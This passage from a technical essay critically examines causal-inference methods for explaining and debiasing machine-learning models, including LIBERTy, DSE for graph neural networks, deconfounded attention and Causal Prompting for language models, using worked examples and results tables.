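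A concept such as gender can affect a model's answers even if swapping it changes them no more often than paraphrasing does. Paraphrasing might shift answers in every direction, while swapping the gender shifts them all in one. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend regression, which estimates the direction and size of the shift. They also recommend comparing the model's probabilities, because a probability can fall from 95% to 85% without changing the answer.

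*RATE* (2024) handles unwanted changes differently. It studies reward models, which score a language model's responses. To measure the effect of sentiment, it has a language model rewrite a negative response as positive, then rewrite the result as negative again. It compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original. If the rewriter fixes typos or makes the tone more formal, both rewrites have those changes, so their effects on the scores cancel. They cancel completely only if the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions.

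### Generating data from a known causal model

Real data don't include correct answers for checking such estimates, so Toker and colleagues write the causal model themselves. In LIBERTy, equations with random noise determine the concepts, and GPT-4o turns the concepts into a text of about 300 words. GPT-4o also receives a persona and a template, which make the texts more varied and realistic. To find out what the text would have been if a concept had been different, they keep the noise, persona and template, change the concept, recalculate everything it affects, and have GPT-4o write the text again. GPT-4o runs without random sampling, so the same instructions should produce the same text.

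One of the three data sets consists of interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether the nurse will experience workplace violence. The department is a number from 0 to 3, computed by rounding

0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise

For a man (gender = 1) with race code 0 and a noise term of 0.8, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2, the psychiatric department. If he had been a woman (gender = 0), the sum would be 1.2, which rounds to 1, intensive care. LIBERTy's second text therefore changes both the gender and the department. An editor asked to change the gender cannot know that the department should change too. The other data sets are forum posts describing symptoms and personal statements from job applicants.

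Toker and colleagues used LIBERTy to score explanations of five language models, including GPT-4o. The error is the average distance between a method's estimated effect and the reference effect. The order score measures how often a method correctly ranks two changes by the size of their effect on each possible answer.

| Method | Error (0 is perfect) | Order score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, with similarity judged by a model trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
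| Matching on similar predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on identical predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching on general text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Editing by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept from the model's representation (symptom data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Editing had an order score close to chance, although it had beaten matching on an earlier benchmark of short restaurant reviews. People wrote that benchmark's reference texts by editing the originals, and Toker and colleagues argue that the language model did well there because it edits as people do, which differs from estimating a causal effect.

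Their explanation is plausible, but LIBERTy may favour matching. An editor that misses the change of department measures something closer to a direct effect than the total effect LIBERTy uses as its reference. This can't fully explain editing's higher error, because matching on identical concepts also holds the department fixed and scored better. The matched texts also come from GPT-4o, like the reference texts, while Gemini did the editing. The best matching method had a further advantage with one of the five models. It measures similarity with a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, and its error was only 0.16 when the explained model was also a fine-tuned DeBERTa. For GPT-4o its error was 0.48, compared with 0.58 for editing.

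Telling the editor about the causal graph did not help either. The paper says the best prompt fixed the confounders and let the mediators vary, and it uses that prompt in its main results. But in its comparison on the job applications, a prompt that fixed every other concept had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and a better order score. The difference is too small to change the ranking in the table.

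Yang and colleagues' objection also applies to LIBERTy's reference effects. When GPT-4o rewrites a text to change one concept, it may also change other words, and those changes may affect the prediction. Toker and colleagues count such changes as part of the effect because GPT-4o is part of their causal model. This is consistent, but it means an individual reference effect is not purely a response to gender or race. GPT-4o also doesn't always express the concepts it is given. Human readers could find or infer 94% of them overall, but only 85% in the job applications.

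LIBERTy can also measure how strongly a model responds to each concept. Toker and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is unusually insensitive to demographic concepts and suggest that its developers trained it to be. That holds for the gender and age of job applicants, but in the nurse interviews GPT-4o responded to race most strongly of the five models. Its response was 0.72, higher than the true effect of race on violence in the simulation (0.48).

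### A graph of the concepts a language model uses

So far the causal graph has described how the world produces a text. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, reverse part of it to describe how a model reads one:

text → concepts → prediction

The concepts here represent how the model interprets the text. The model generates concepts that distinguish the possible answers, then labels each text with the answers each concept supports. For example, it may label a headache as supporting both migraine and sinusitis.

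The original texts cover few combinations of concepts, so the model also writes new ones. For example, it might remove the mention of light from a description of a patient whose headache gets worse in the light, so that the text suggests migraine less strongly. The method keeps the new text if the target concept changed as intended and at most one or two other concepts changed. Otherwise, the model tries again, up to five times. Each accepted text becomes the starting point for the next edit. Finally, an algorithm uses all the accepted texts to learn a graph, which may contain cycles.

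Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues applied this to three language models. The models used similar concepts for medical posts but connected them differently, while for film reviews the concepts differed too. If the graphs are right, they could help someone choose between two equally accurate models.

There is no correct graph to compare these graphs with, so the paper checks whether a node's parents predict it well. For diagnoses made by the model gpt-oss-20b, predictions from the parents were 67% accurate, while predictions from other sets of concepts averaged 59%. The parents win this comparison easily, because the other sets include very small ones and exclude any that contain all the parents. Good prediction is also not evidence of causation, as the fever in the earlier examples shows.

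The 67% points to a further problem. The graph assumes that the text affects the diagnosis only through the listed concepts, and the model chooses its diagnosis without random sampling. If the assumption were true and the labels accurate, the concepts should account for nearly every diagnosis. The parents fail on a third of them. Some of this may be because the check uses a simple logistic regression, but unlisted concepts are an obvious alternative. They would open the path

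listed concept ← text → unlisted concept → prediction

An analyst can't adjust for the text itself, because hardly any text occurs twice.

The labels are another weak point because the same model labels the texts, edits them and judges the edits. The labels also record which answer each concept supports. If the model initially predicts migraine from the text as a whole and then labels each symptom to match, that prediction is a common cause of the labels and the final diagnosis. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues acknowledge that the model's judgements may not be faithful and suggest checking them with human reviewers or other models.

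### Putting the concepts inside the network

Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, remove the confounding by changing the network. They keep its layers up to the last internal one, L, and train two new parts. An encoder turns L into one vector per concept, M, and a head computes the output from those vectors alone:

X → L → M → Ŷ

Once someone sets M, only random noise inside the head can still change the output. That noise is independent of everything before it, so no hidden variable can affect both M and Ŷ. Two concept vectors share the cause L, but the designers' list of vectors is complete, so the other vectors block every backdoor path, as the other inputs do in the police model.

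This does not ensure that the output depends on the right concepts, so the training has three further aims. The concepts that are present should be enough to produce the correct output, their contributions should add up, and absent concepts should have no effect. To enforce the last aim, the training replaces an absent concept's vector with one representing its presence and penalises any change in the output. This is odd, since we would expect a model that uses a concept to respond when the concept appears.

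Rountree and colleagues measured how much of the effect on the output passes through concepts that are actually present:

| Task | Their network | The same network without the extra aims | Earlier concept-based network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying an aircraft behind another | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Driving a simulated car | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |
| Identifying bird species | Not tested | 91.3% | 41.6% |

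The earlier networks recognised the concepts almost as accurately, so recognising a concept is different from using it. In the two control tasks, the earlier networks' percentages are what we would expect if every concept mattered equally, whether present or not. Most of the improvement comes from the new design rather than the causal training. Training pushes an absent concept's vector towards zero, and in the head a zero vector contributes nothing directly to the output.

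Rountree and colleagues' main method compares similar inputs that differ in one concept. The bird data set assigns its 112 attributes by species, so it had too few such pairs, which is another case of the positivity problem. For this data set, they had to use a simpler measure that removes one concept at a time.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that each vector carries only the concept it is named after. A vector's length shows whether the concept is present, but its direction can carry other information about the input. Each vector in the aircraft network has 16 dimensions. An unlisted property can't bypass the concept vectors, but one of them can encode it, and the explanation would then attribute its effect to "climb" or "dive". Rountree and colleagues assume that the list captures the main factors behind the output and that the labels are good. When they made 10% of the aircraft labels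 wrong, the share passing through the right concepts fell from 97% to 72%, while concept recognition accuracy hardly changed.

The causal claims in these explanations apply only to the new network, from the concept vectors to the output. They don't cover how the world produces the concepts or how the original network used them. Explaining a system already in use this way requires replacing its final layers, which can make it less accurate. In the driving task, the new network's error in imitating the original driver was 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier concept-based network, although both could complete the track.

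## Can the frontdoor formula correct explanations tested on unnatural inputs?

Some models take a whole structure, such as a molecule, as input, and explanations of their predictions usually pick out a part of it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used the frontdoor formula in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* to check whether an explanation had picked out the right part. They call their method Deconfounded Subgraph Evaluation (DSE).

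The models are graph neural networks, which take as input a set of nodes joined by edges, such as atoms joined by bonds. These edges are part of the data, not causal arrows. *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (Jiang, Liu and Xiong, 2023) describes the usual design. Each node starts with a list of numbers, which might record the type of atom. In every layer, each node combines its neighbours' numbers with its own, so after three layers its numbers depend on every node up to three edges away. To classify a whole molecule, the network pools the numbers from all the nodes and computes a probability for each class.

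An explanation of the result is a subgraph, typically the 15% or 20% of edges that an explanation method scored highest. The standard test is to feed the network only this subgraph. If the network still gives the original class a high probability, the explanation passes.

### A correct explanation that fails the test

A fragment of an input often doesn't look like a complete one. For example, deleting bonds from a molecule can leave a structure that breaks the rules of chemistry, and the network wasn't trained on such inputs.

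Wu and colleagues give an example from TR3, a synthetic data set of 3,000 graphs. Each is a random tree attached to a house, a cycle or a crane, and this shape determines the label. A network classified one graph as "house", but when it received only the house, it gave that class a probability of 0.21, below the one-third expected from guessing. It gave "house" a probability of 0.70 when it received a different subgraph with less of the information that distinguishes the classes. Across the data set, the correct shapes alone averaged 0.438, compared with 0.958 for complete graphs.

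"Correct" here means that the shape determines the label Y. The network's output Ŷ might also depend on something else, such as how the house joins the tree. The low score would then partly reflect how the network works. Wu and colleagues accept that their reference explanations may not exactly match how the network makes its predictions.

### Distribution shift as a confounder

Wu and colleagues blame the low score on confounding. Let S be the subgraph and Ŷ the network's output. They add an unobserved variable D, called distribution shift, which affects both:

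S ← D → Ŷ, with a further arrow S → Ŷ

Nobody can measure D, so they can't adjust for it. Instead they introduce a mediator M, a complete and realistic graph built around the subgraph. The causal graph becomes S → M → Ŷ, with arrows from D to S and Ŷ. They argue that D has no arrow into M because M follows the distribution of real data. This is the smoking graph again, with the subgraph as smoking, the completed graph as tar and distribution shift as the genotype. The frontdoor formula then gives

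P(ŷ | do(s)) = Σm P(m | s) Σs' P(ŷ | m, s') P(s')

The completed graphs don't exist in the data, so a generator has to make them. Wu and colleagues delete random edges from real graphs and train the generator to restore them. An encoder turns each node into a partly random vector, and a decoder calculates the probability of an edge between two nodes from their vectors. The training objective favors restoring the missing edges, keeping the vectors close to a standard normal distribution, giving graphs of the same class similar representations, and producing completed graphs that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

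The method scores an explanation by generating many completions and running the original network on them. In one example, a network classified a film review as negative, and the explanation included "weak" and the link between "n't" and "funny". The subgraph scored 0.385 on its own and 0.913 with 50 completions.

### How well the completed graphs worked

Wu and colleagues used DSE to rank six explanation methods on three data sets: TR3, handwritten digits converted into graphs of 75 nodes, and sentences from film reviews with words as nodes. For TR3 and the digits, the reference ranking depended on how much of each explanation lay inside the correct shape or digit. For the reviews, 70 volunteers chose the best explanations. The table shows the rank correlation with the reference, where 1 is perfect agreement.

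| Data | Subgraph alone | Completed graphs (DSE) |
|---|---|---|
| TR3 | 0.011 | 0.943 |
| Digits | −0.142 | 0.943 |
| Film reviews | 0.657 | 0.714 |

The improvement on the first two data sets is large. On TR3, the network labelled many kinds of fragments as cycles, so the standard test could hardly distinguish between the explanation methods. In one case, the bare subgraph scored 0% no matter how many edges of the correct shape it included, while its DSE score rose as edges were added.

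But six methods are a small sample for a ranking, and the digit result is weaker than it looks. Its six DSE scores all lie between 10.8% and 12.3%, and guessing among ten digits would give about 10%. The network therefore barely recognised the digit in the completed graphs, and the ranking depends on differences of a point or less between most of the methods.

Scores for individual explanations improved less than the rankings. The most notable gain Wu and colleagues report is for one method on the digits, where the correlation between an explanation's score and its accuracy rose from −0.11 to 0.17. They attribute the remaining weak correlations to the generator, which raised the average score of the correct TR3 shapes only from 0.438 to 0.603, compared with 0.451 for filling in edges at random and 0.958 for real graphs.

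### Can distribution shift confound anything?

In an appendix, Wu and colleagues explain that D combines the training data, the network's weights and the explanation method. The training data determine the weights, which determine the output and influence which subgraph the explanation method selects. If we compared many networks with different weights, the weights could therefore be a common cause of the subgraph and the output.

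However, an explanation concerns one network, and its weights are fixed, so they can't make two variables vary together. In terms of the backdoor criterion, testing every subgraph on the same network conditions on its weights, which blocks every path from the subgraph through D to the output. The analyst can do this without knowing the weights.

In the house example, the network gives the bare house 0.21 whether an explanation method selected it, a person drew it or a coin toss picked it. P(ŷ | s) and P(ŷ | do(s)) are therefore equal, so there is no confounding, and 0.21 is exactly the effect of feeding the network that fragment. The problem is distribution shift. The fragment is unlike anything in the training data, so its score is weak evidence of how the network classifies complete graphs. Running the police model on a 90-degree day with only 200 ice cream sales is the same kind of extrapolation.

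### Why the inner sum drops out

Suppose we accept the causal graph anyway. In the smoking study, the inner sum mattered because people's smoking habits helped predict their cancer risk even when their tar level was known.

In DSE, the network receives only the completed graph m and computes its output f(m) from that. Once we know m, it makes no difference which subgraph s' someone started with. The inner sum is therefore

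Σs' P(ŷ | m, s') P(s') = f(m) Σs' P(s') = f(m)

and the whole formula reduces to

P(ŷ | do(s)) = Σm P(m | s) f(m) = E[f(M) | S = s]

Suppose a subgraph has three possible completions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the network gives them scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The subgraph's score is 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.75, and information about other subgraphs can't change it.

Wu and colleagues present the inner sum as an advantage over FIDO, an earlier image method that also averages over realistic completions. They argue that FIDO is biased because it doesn't reweight the subgraphs by P(s') / P(s' | m). But when the output depends only on m, each set of weights adds up to 1 and multiplies the same f(m), so the two formulas agree. Their diagram of the method also defines the DSE score as the average probability over the generated graphs, which is the short formula.

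The inner sum has a positivity problem too. It requires every completed graph to occur with every subgraph, but by design a completed graph contains the subgraph it came from. A completion without a house can't have started from a house, so we can't estimate P(ŷ | m, s') from the data for such a pair. We can fill in the missing values only because we know the network's prediction for m doesn't depend on s', which also makes the sum unnecessary.

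Jiang and colleagues accept DSE as a valid use of the frontdoor criterion. They think the two conditions about backdoor paths hold naturally, and that training the generator to capture class information helps M intercept the whole effect. M intercepts the whole effect however the generator is trained, because the network receives only M, but the conditions about backdoor paths are in doubt. The generator learns from the training data, which are part of D, so if D varied as the argument requires, the path S ← D → M would be open. The frontdoor formula can't correct for an unmeasured common cause of the treatment and the mediator.

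The generator's encoder receives the original graph G as well as the subgraph, which creates another path, S ← G → M. A completion could therefore restore the correct class from information that the explanation left out, giving a poor explanation a good score. The low scores on the digits suggest that this didn't happen much there, but the design doesn't prevent it.

### What the average over completions measures

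The short formula is a conditional expectation, the same kind of average that conditional Shapley values use for missing inputs. In *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reach essentially the same average without a causal graph or the do-operator. To predict a label from a subgraph, they average the network's predictions over whole graphs that are likely given that subgraph. Their graph generator also combines the subgraph with an altered version of the rest of the original graph.

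This is a reasonable way to measure how much part of an input reveals about the network's prediction for a realistic complete input. The results of Wu and colleagues are evidence that such an average can rank explanation methods better than running the network on bare fragments. But the same completions would give the same scores without the frontdoor formula, so the results are not evidence that the formula removed a confounder.

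Like conditional Shapley values, the average can also give credit to a part that the network doesn't use. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with molecules that may cause genetic mutations. In its data, molecules with a harmless chlorine atom usually also have an amino group, which does cause mutations. A generator that receives the chlorine tends to add an amino group, so the chlorine gets a high score. If the network outputs 0.9 for molecules with an amino group and 0.1 for all others, and the generator adds an amino group in 90% of completions, the chlorine's score is 0.82, even though the network ignores chlorine.

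### Later tests and alternatives

Fang and colleagues, three of whom also worked on DSE, retested it using its public code. The reference this time was how much of the correct explanation each subgraph recovered. The table shows the share of pairs of explanation methods that each test put in the right order, so random ordering would average 0.5. OAR is the test that Fang and colleagues propose.

| Data | Subgraph alone | DSE | OAR |
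|---|---|---|---|
| BA3 (synthetic) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| TR3 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Digits | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Molecules | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Some of the printed ranks for the digits don't match the printed scores. Recalculating from the scores gives 0.27 for both the bare subgraph and DSE, and 0.87 for OAR. Either way, DSE no longer has the large advantage it had shown on TR3 and the digits. This suggests that the original gains depended on the setup, although it is not an exact replication because the networks and some of the explanation methods were different. In eight further comparisons using individual explanations, DSE did slightly better than the bare subgraph in six.

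OAR keeps the explanation in place, deletes a few random edges from the rest of the graph, and averages the network's outputs, giving more weight to realistic graphs. If the explanation contains what matters, these deletions should hardly change the prediction. Because most of the original graph stays, the test doesn't need a generator to fill in the missing part. It still needs a model to estimate how realistic each graph is, though a simpler version without the weighting ordered 80% to 93% of the pairs correctly.

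Other researchers have also treated unnatural inputs as a statistical problem with no confounder. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) attributes the failures of removal tests to distribution shift. *F-Fidelity* (2024) describes the 2023 paper's remedy as removing smaller, randomly chosen pieces so that the inputs stay closer to the training data. Another approach is to retrain the network on damaged graphs, but then the test evaluates a different network from the one that made the prediction.

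Even without confounding, the effect of removing an edge may not be well defined. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) distinguishes deleting an edge from silencing the message that passes along it. Suppose a node averages messages of 3, 6 and 9 from its neighbours. Deleting the edges that carry the 3 and the 6 leaves an average of 9. Silencing those messages replaces them with zeros, which makes the average 3.

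In networks that simply add up their messages, the two operations for removing an edge give the same result. Di Mauro and colleagues compared them in 11 combinations of data set and network type where they can differ. For each, they ranked the edges once with each operation, then tested both rankings under both operations. In nine of the 11, each ranking did better under the operation used to build it, so the choice of operation could change which explanation looked better.

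## Do "deconfounded" networks and prompts estimate the effect they name?

Researchers have also built the backdoor and frontdoor formulas into models to try to make predictions less biased. They usually worry that a model has learned an association that holds in its training data but not elsewhere. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell sea turtles from tortoises. Most photographs of sea turtles have blue water in the background, so the classifier will probably learn to rely on the water, whereas a marine biologist would look at the feet or the shell. Designers who treat the background as a confounder and try to adjust for it call the resulting network "deconfounded".

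Papers on "deconfounded" networks usually claim that the network gives better answers, especially on unfamiliar data, and that it does so by computing P(y | do(x)) instead of P(y | x). These claims need separate evidence because a method can give better answers without estimating any causal effect.

### A stored list of confounders

Backdoor adjustment averages P(y | x, z) over the values z of the confounder. Most image collections don't record the confounder, so designers list what they think it is, such as the kinds of object or background common in the training images. They call this list a confounder dictionary. For each item, the network stores a vector, typically an average of the features it computed from images containing that item.

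For each new image, an attention module compares the image's features with each stored vector and gives similar vectors more weight. The network adds up the weighted vectors, combines the sum with the image's features and computes a score for each label. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

Taken literally, the adjustment formula requires a separate set of probabilities for every z, followed by an average. Designers save this work by averaging the scores and applying the softmax once. If s(x, z) stands for the scores, the approximation is

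Σz softmax(s(x, z)) P(z) ≈ softmax(Σz s(x, z) P(z))

The right-hand side is called the normalised weighted geometric mean because it is a geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2015 paper on image captioning for it. The approximation can be very inaccurate. Suppose two backgrounds are equally common, and the network gives "sea turtle" a probability of 0.99 with one and 0.50 with the other. The correct average is 0.745, but the approximation gives 0.91.

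The weights have a worse problem. In the simplest designs, each score is the sum of a part that depends on the image and a part that depends on z. Averaging over P(z) then adds the same constants to every image's scores, and an ordinary network can learn those constants without a dictionary. The attention module avoids this by making the average differ between images. But if it gives the "sea" vector more weight when the image contains blue water, it moves from P(z) towards P(z | x), the weighting that adjustment is supposed to replace.

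Training also pushes the network toward the unadjusted figures. Suppose a network for the study of 700 patients stores one vector for men and one for women, but its only input is whether the patient took the drug. However it combines the vectors, it can produce only two outputs, one for patients who took the drug and one for those who didn't. Fitting the recorded recoveries moves these outputs to the misleading figures of 78% with the drug and 83% without. To adjust properly, the analyst would train the network on each patient's sex as well as the drug, then average its predictions over the two sexes. That gives about 83% with the drug and 78% without.

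A dictionary may still improve predictions, because real networks don't fit P(y | x) perfectly and an extra module can steer training towards features that work better on new images. This would be a good reason to use one, even though the outputs would not be interventional probabilities.

### Frontdoor attention and the missing pairs

Designers can't list an unknown confounder, so some turned to the frontdoor formula. Zhang and colleagues cite two examples from 2021, *Deconfounded Image Captioning* and *Causal Attention for Vision-Language Tasks*. In causal attention, X is the image, Y is the caption or answer, and the mediator M is the features the network selects from the image. One attention module weights features of the current image to represent P(m | x). Another brings in features from other training images to represent the sum over x'. The network combines both and applies one softmax,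 using the same approximation as before. The weights on the other images again depend on the current image, whereas the formula weights them by P(x').

The same image always produces the same features, so the mediator here is also a deterministic function of the input, M = g(X). The frontdoor formula requires P(y | m, x') for every pairing of m and x', but most of these pairings never occur.

The smallest example has two values. Let X be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let M = X. Suppose Y = 1 in 90% of cases with X = 1 and in 10% of cases with X = 0. The frontdoor formula gives

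P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = ½ P(Y = 1 | M = 1, X = 0) + ½ P(Y = 1 | M = 1, X = 1) = ½q + 0.45

where q is the rate of Y = 1 among cases with M = 1 and X = 0. There are no such cases, so q could be anything from 0 to 1, and the answer anything from 0.45 to 0.95. If Y depends only on M, then q is 0.9 and the answer is 0.9. If Y depends only on a hidden confounder that always equals X, then q is 0.1 and the answer is 0.5. Both possibilities fit the same records, however many there are.

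A network will return a number for the missing pair if it is given the selected features of one image and the features of another. But no training label shows whether the number is right, because every labelled image comes with its own mediator. For the graph networks in the previous section, the missing values were known because the output depended only on the completed graph. That doesn't help someone who wants the right caption rather than the network's output.

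### Written reasoning as the mediator

A language model's written reasoning can serve as a mediator that isn't deterministic. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different reasoning. Causal Prompting, released in 2024 and published at a 2025 conference, uses the smoking graph with the prompt as X, the reasoning as M and the model's answer as Ŷ. The hidden confounder stands for biases the model picked up in training.

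The method answers a question in five steps:

1. **Sampling.** The model receives the question with a few worked examples and writes 40 chains of reasoning.
2. **Clustering.** An encoder, a smaller network that turns text into vectors, maps each chain to a point. A standard algorithm sorts the points into eight clusters, and the chain nearest the centre of each cluster represents it.
3. **Weighting.** The share of the 40 chains in a cluster serves as the estimate of P(m | x).
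4. **Answering again.** For each representative chain, the method searches the training set for problems that the model got wrong with similar reasoning. It puts one to three of them into a new prompt, each with the wrong reasoning and a corrected version. The model then improves the representative chain and answers, ten times. The share of the ten that give a particular answer serves as the estimate of P(ŷ | do(m)).
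5. **Voting.** Each answer's score is the sum of these shares, weighted by the size of the clusters.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a merchant can buy jewellery worth $5,000, which is expected to rise by 2.5%, or gadgets worth $8,000, which are expected to rise by 1.2%. The question is how much profit the better purchase would make, and the right answer is $125, from the jewellery. Of the 40 chains, 19 ended in 96 and 18 in 125, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. Many of the wrong chains were based on the gadgets' higher total value after the rise. Causal Prompting gave the right answer, with a score of 0.755 for 125 and 0.1725 for 96.

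Clustering reversed the result before the model answered again. Six of the eight representative chains answered 125, and their clusters contained 33 of the 40 chains, so a vote weighted by cluster size would have given 125 a score of 0.825. At least 12 chains that had answered 96 were in clusters represented by a chain that answered 125, so they counted towards 125. This happened to help here, but the same step could turn a correct majority into a wrong one.

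### Better answers on seven data sets

Zhang and colleagues tested Causal Prompting with Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and GPT-3.5. The tasks were school mathematics, algebra, two kinds of question that require combining facts from several paragraphs, sentiment analysis, fact-checking, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the method with worked examples that showed only answers, with a single chain of reasoning, and with a majority vote over 40 chains. Causal Prompting scored highest overall on every data set with every model. With Llama 3, it beat the majority vote by 2.8 to 6.7 percentage points.

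The results most relevant to bias come from texts that researchers had altered to mislead a model, for example by adding opinions about a laptop's other features to a review. With Llama 2, accuracy on the altered reviews rose from 42.6% to 64.7%, which suggests that the model relied less on superficial cues. Accuracy on the original reviews fell from 75.2% to 73.0%.

The size of the gains is harder to interpret. The method generates 80 further answers after the first 40 chains, though Zhang and colleagues report that it also does better with equal computation. It also uses corrected mistakes, which the majority vote doesn't. When the 40 chains mostly agree, the method keeps their answer without adjustment, and the main results use whichever cut-off for agreement worked best for each model and data set. Applying the adjustment to every question made Llama 3 much worse at the sentiment, fact-checking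 and inference tasks. Zhang and colleagues explain that the wrong and corrected examples usually have opposite labels, which encourages the model to change answers that were already right.

### Which part produces the gain?

The frontdoor formula averages over prompts x' with weights P(x') that don't depend on the reasoning m. Causal Prompting instead keeps the question and picks the examples most similar to m. A few examples chosen this way don't represent the average prompt, although Zhang and colleagues defend the method as a version of the geometric-mean approximation, since a prompt can't contain the whole training set.

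They also tested versions with parts of the method removed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with Llama 3:

| Version | School maths | Algebra | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 40 chains | 82.4 | 56.6 | 52.7 | 41.4 |
| Causal Prompting | 88.0 | 62.8 | 58.5 | 48.1 |
| With randomly chosen examples | 86.1 | 53.0 | 56.9 | 47.4 |
| With eight random chains, equally weighted | 84.5 | 56.7 | 56.4 | 47.1 |
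| With an unweighted vote over the final answers | 81.4 | 45.1 | 55.1 | 41.3 |

Random examples are closer to the formula, because they don't depend on m, but they give worse answers than similar examples on all four data sets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that choosing similar examples gives "a more accurate estimation" of P(ŷ | do(m)). The results show only that it gives more correct answers. A simpler explanation is that a model corrects its reasoning more easily after seeing a similar mistake corrected.

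Zhang and colleagues also say that removing the clusters destroys the estimate of P(m | x), but eight chains drawn at random and weighted equally give an unbiased but noisy estimate of an average over P(m | x). Clustering can introduce bias, as in the jewellery example, where it counted wrong chains as right ones. The unweighted vote distorts P(m | x) because it gives a cluster with one chain as much influence as a cluster with 15, though a method without causal theory would need the same weights. None of these versions isolates the sum over x', the only part of the frontdoor formula that distinguishes it from ordinary sampling.

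### Later methods that leave out the inner sum

*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces full reasoning with short notes to reduce computation. The method writes nine sets of notes, sorts them into four clusters and generates three answers for each. A classifier assigns each question to either the ordinary frontdoor formula or the conditional one, which also adjusts for any background text supplied with the question.

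The sum over x' removes the confounding. The argument for dropping it is that the question is fixed while the model is answering, but x' ranges over all possible questions, not just the one being asked. Without the sum, the formula reduces to P(ŷ | x), as in the smoking example, and that is the quantity the method was meant to correct.

*Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) omits the same sum from the conditional formula, which leaves Σe P(ŷ | x, e) P(e), where e is the background text. This is backdoor adjustment for the text alone, and it does not adjust for the hidden confounder that motivated the method.

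Their estimates also replace the formula's P(ŷ | m, x, e) with a different quantity. The method swaps important names in the background text for others, has the model reason again, and keeps the new chains that resemble the original one. It then uses the share of those chains whose answer has changed. If eight out of ten give a new answer, the original answer gets 0.8, although its probability among those chains is 0.2. The score may still be a useful sign that the model was using the text.

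*Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method to decide when a model should decline to answer. The model is asked to consider a question from several aspects. For example, "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?" has a familiar answer in fiction but no definite one in history. Their formula, Σm P(m | x, w) P(ŷ | m, x, w), where w is the aspect, equals P(ŷ | x, w) by the law of total probability.

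The paper estimates the effect of each aspect with a "doubly robust" estimator, which can stay accurate when one of its two fitted models is wrong. The estimator averages the log-probabilities of the answers from each chain, weights each average by how often the chain was used, and adds a correction for the remaining errors. Suppose one chain leads to two answers with log-probabilities of −0.2 and −0.4, and another leads to one answer with −0.9. The weighted average is ⅔ × (−0.3) + ⅓ × (−0.9) = −0.5. The correction is zero because deviations from each chain's own average always cancel. The "causal effect" of an aspect is therefore just the mean log-probability of its answers, which is the model's average confidence in them.

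With GPT-4.1, replacing the estimated effects with equal ones cut accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 91.4% to 86.2%. The confidence therefore helps the method decide when to answer, but this doesn't require a causal interpretation.

### Can training data confound a prompt and its answer?

All these methods assume a hidden cause of both the prompt and the answer, but it is hard to see what that could be for one trained model. As with the graph networks, the training data and weights are fixed, so they can't make the prompt and the answer vary together. The experimenter also chooses the prompt, so no arrow enters the prompt variable X. Running a prompt is therefore already an intervention, and P(ŷ | do(x)) equals P(ŷ | x).

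Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2025) come close to accepting this in *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models*. They introduce their formula by saying that intervention on the prompt is "impossible" in their task, but shortly afterwards they call it "feasible" because the experimenter fully controls the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues describe the confounder U as a latent concept, or an implicit result, that the model follows instead of its written reasoning. But the model forms such a concept while processing the prompt X, so the arrows would run X → U → Ŷ, which makes U a mediator.

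Even if a defender defines the outcome Y as the correct answer, the whole input and Y are not confounded. A mathematics question determines its correct answer, and no hidden cause can change it. Sentiment and image labels are less certain, but annotators assign them after seeing the text or picture. Liu and colleagues recommend this view of image classification, in which the pixels cause the annotator's label. Confounding can then arise between parts of an input, such as the shell and the blue water, so an analyst who wants to adjust for the water has to treat the shell as the cause and the water as a separate variable. Causal Prompting instead treats the whole prompt as X.

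The other reply is that the confounding happened during training. Training data can teach a model to associate irrelevant words with an answer, and different data might have produced a better model. But changing the training data would be a different intervention. Sampling 40 chains from the finished model doesn't vary its training data, so it can't provide the evidence a frontdoor estimate would need.

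When records come from several models, the choice of model can confound the effect of the prompt on the quality of the answer. For example, experienced users might prefer one model and also write more detailed prompts. Backdoor adjustment for the model that produced each answer corrects for this.

### When the answer bypasses the reasoning

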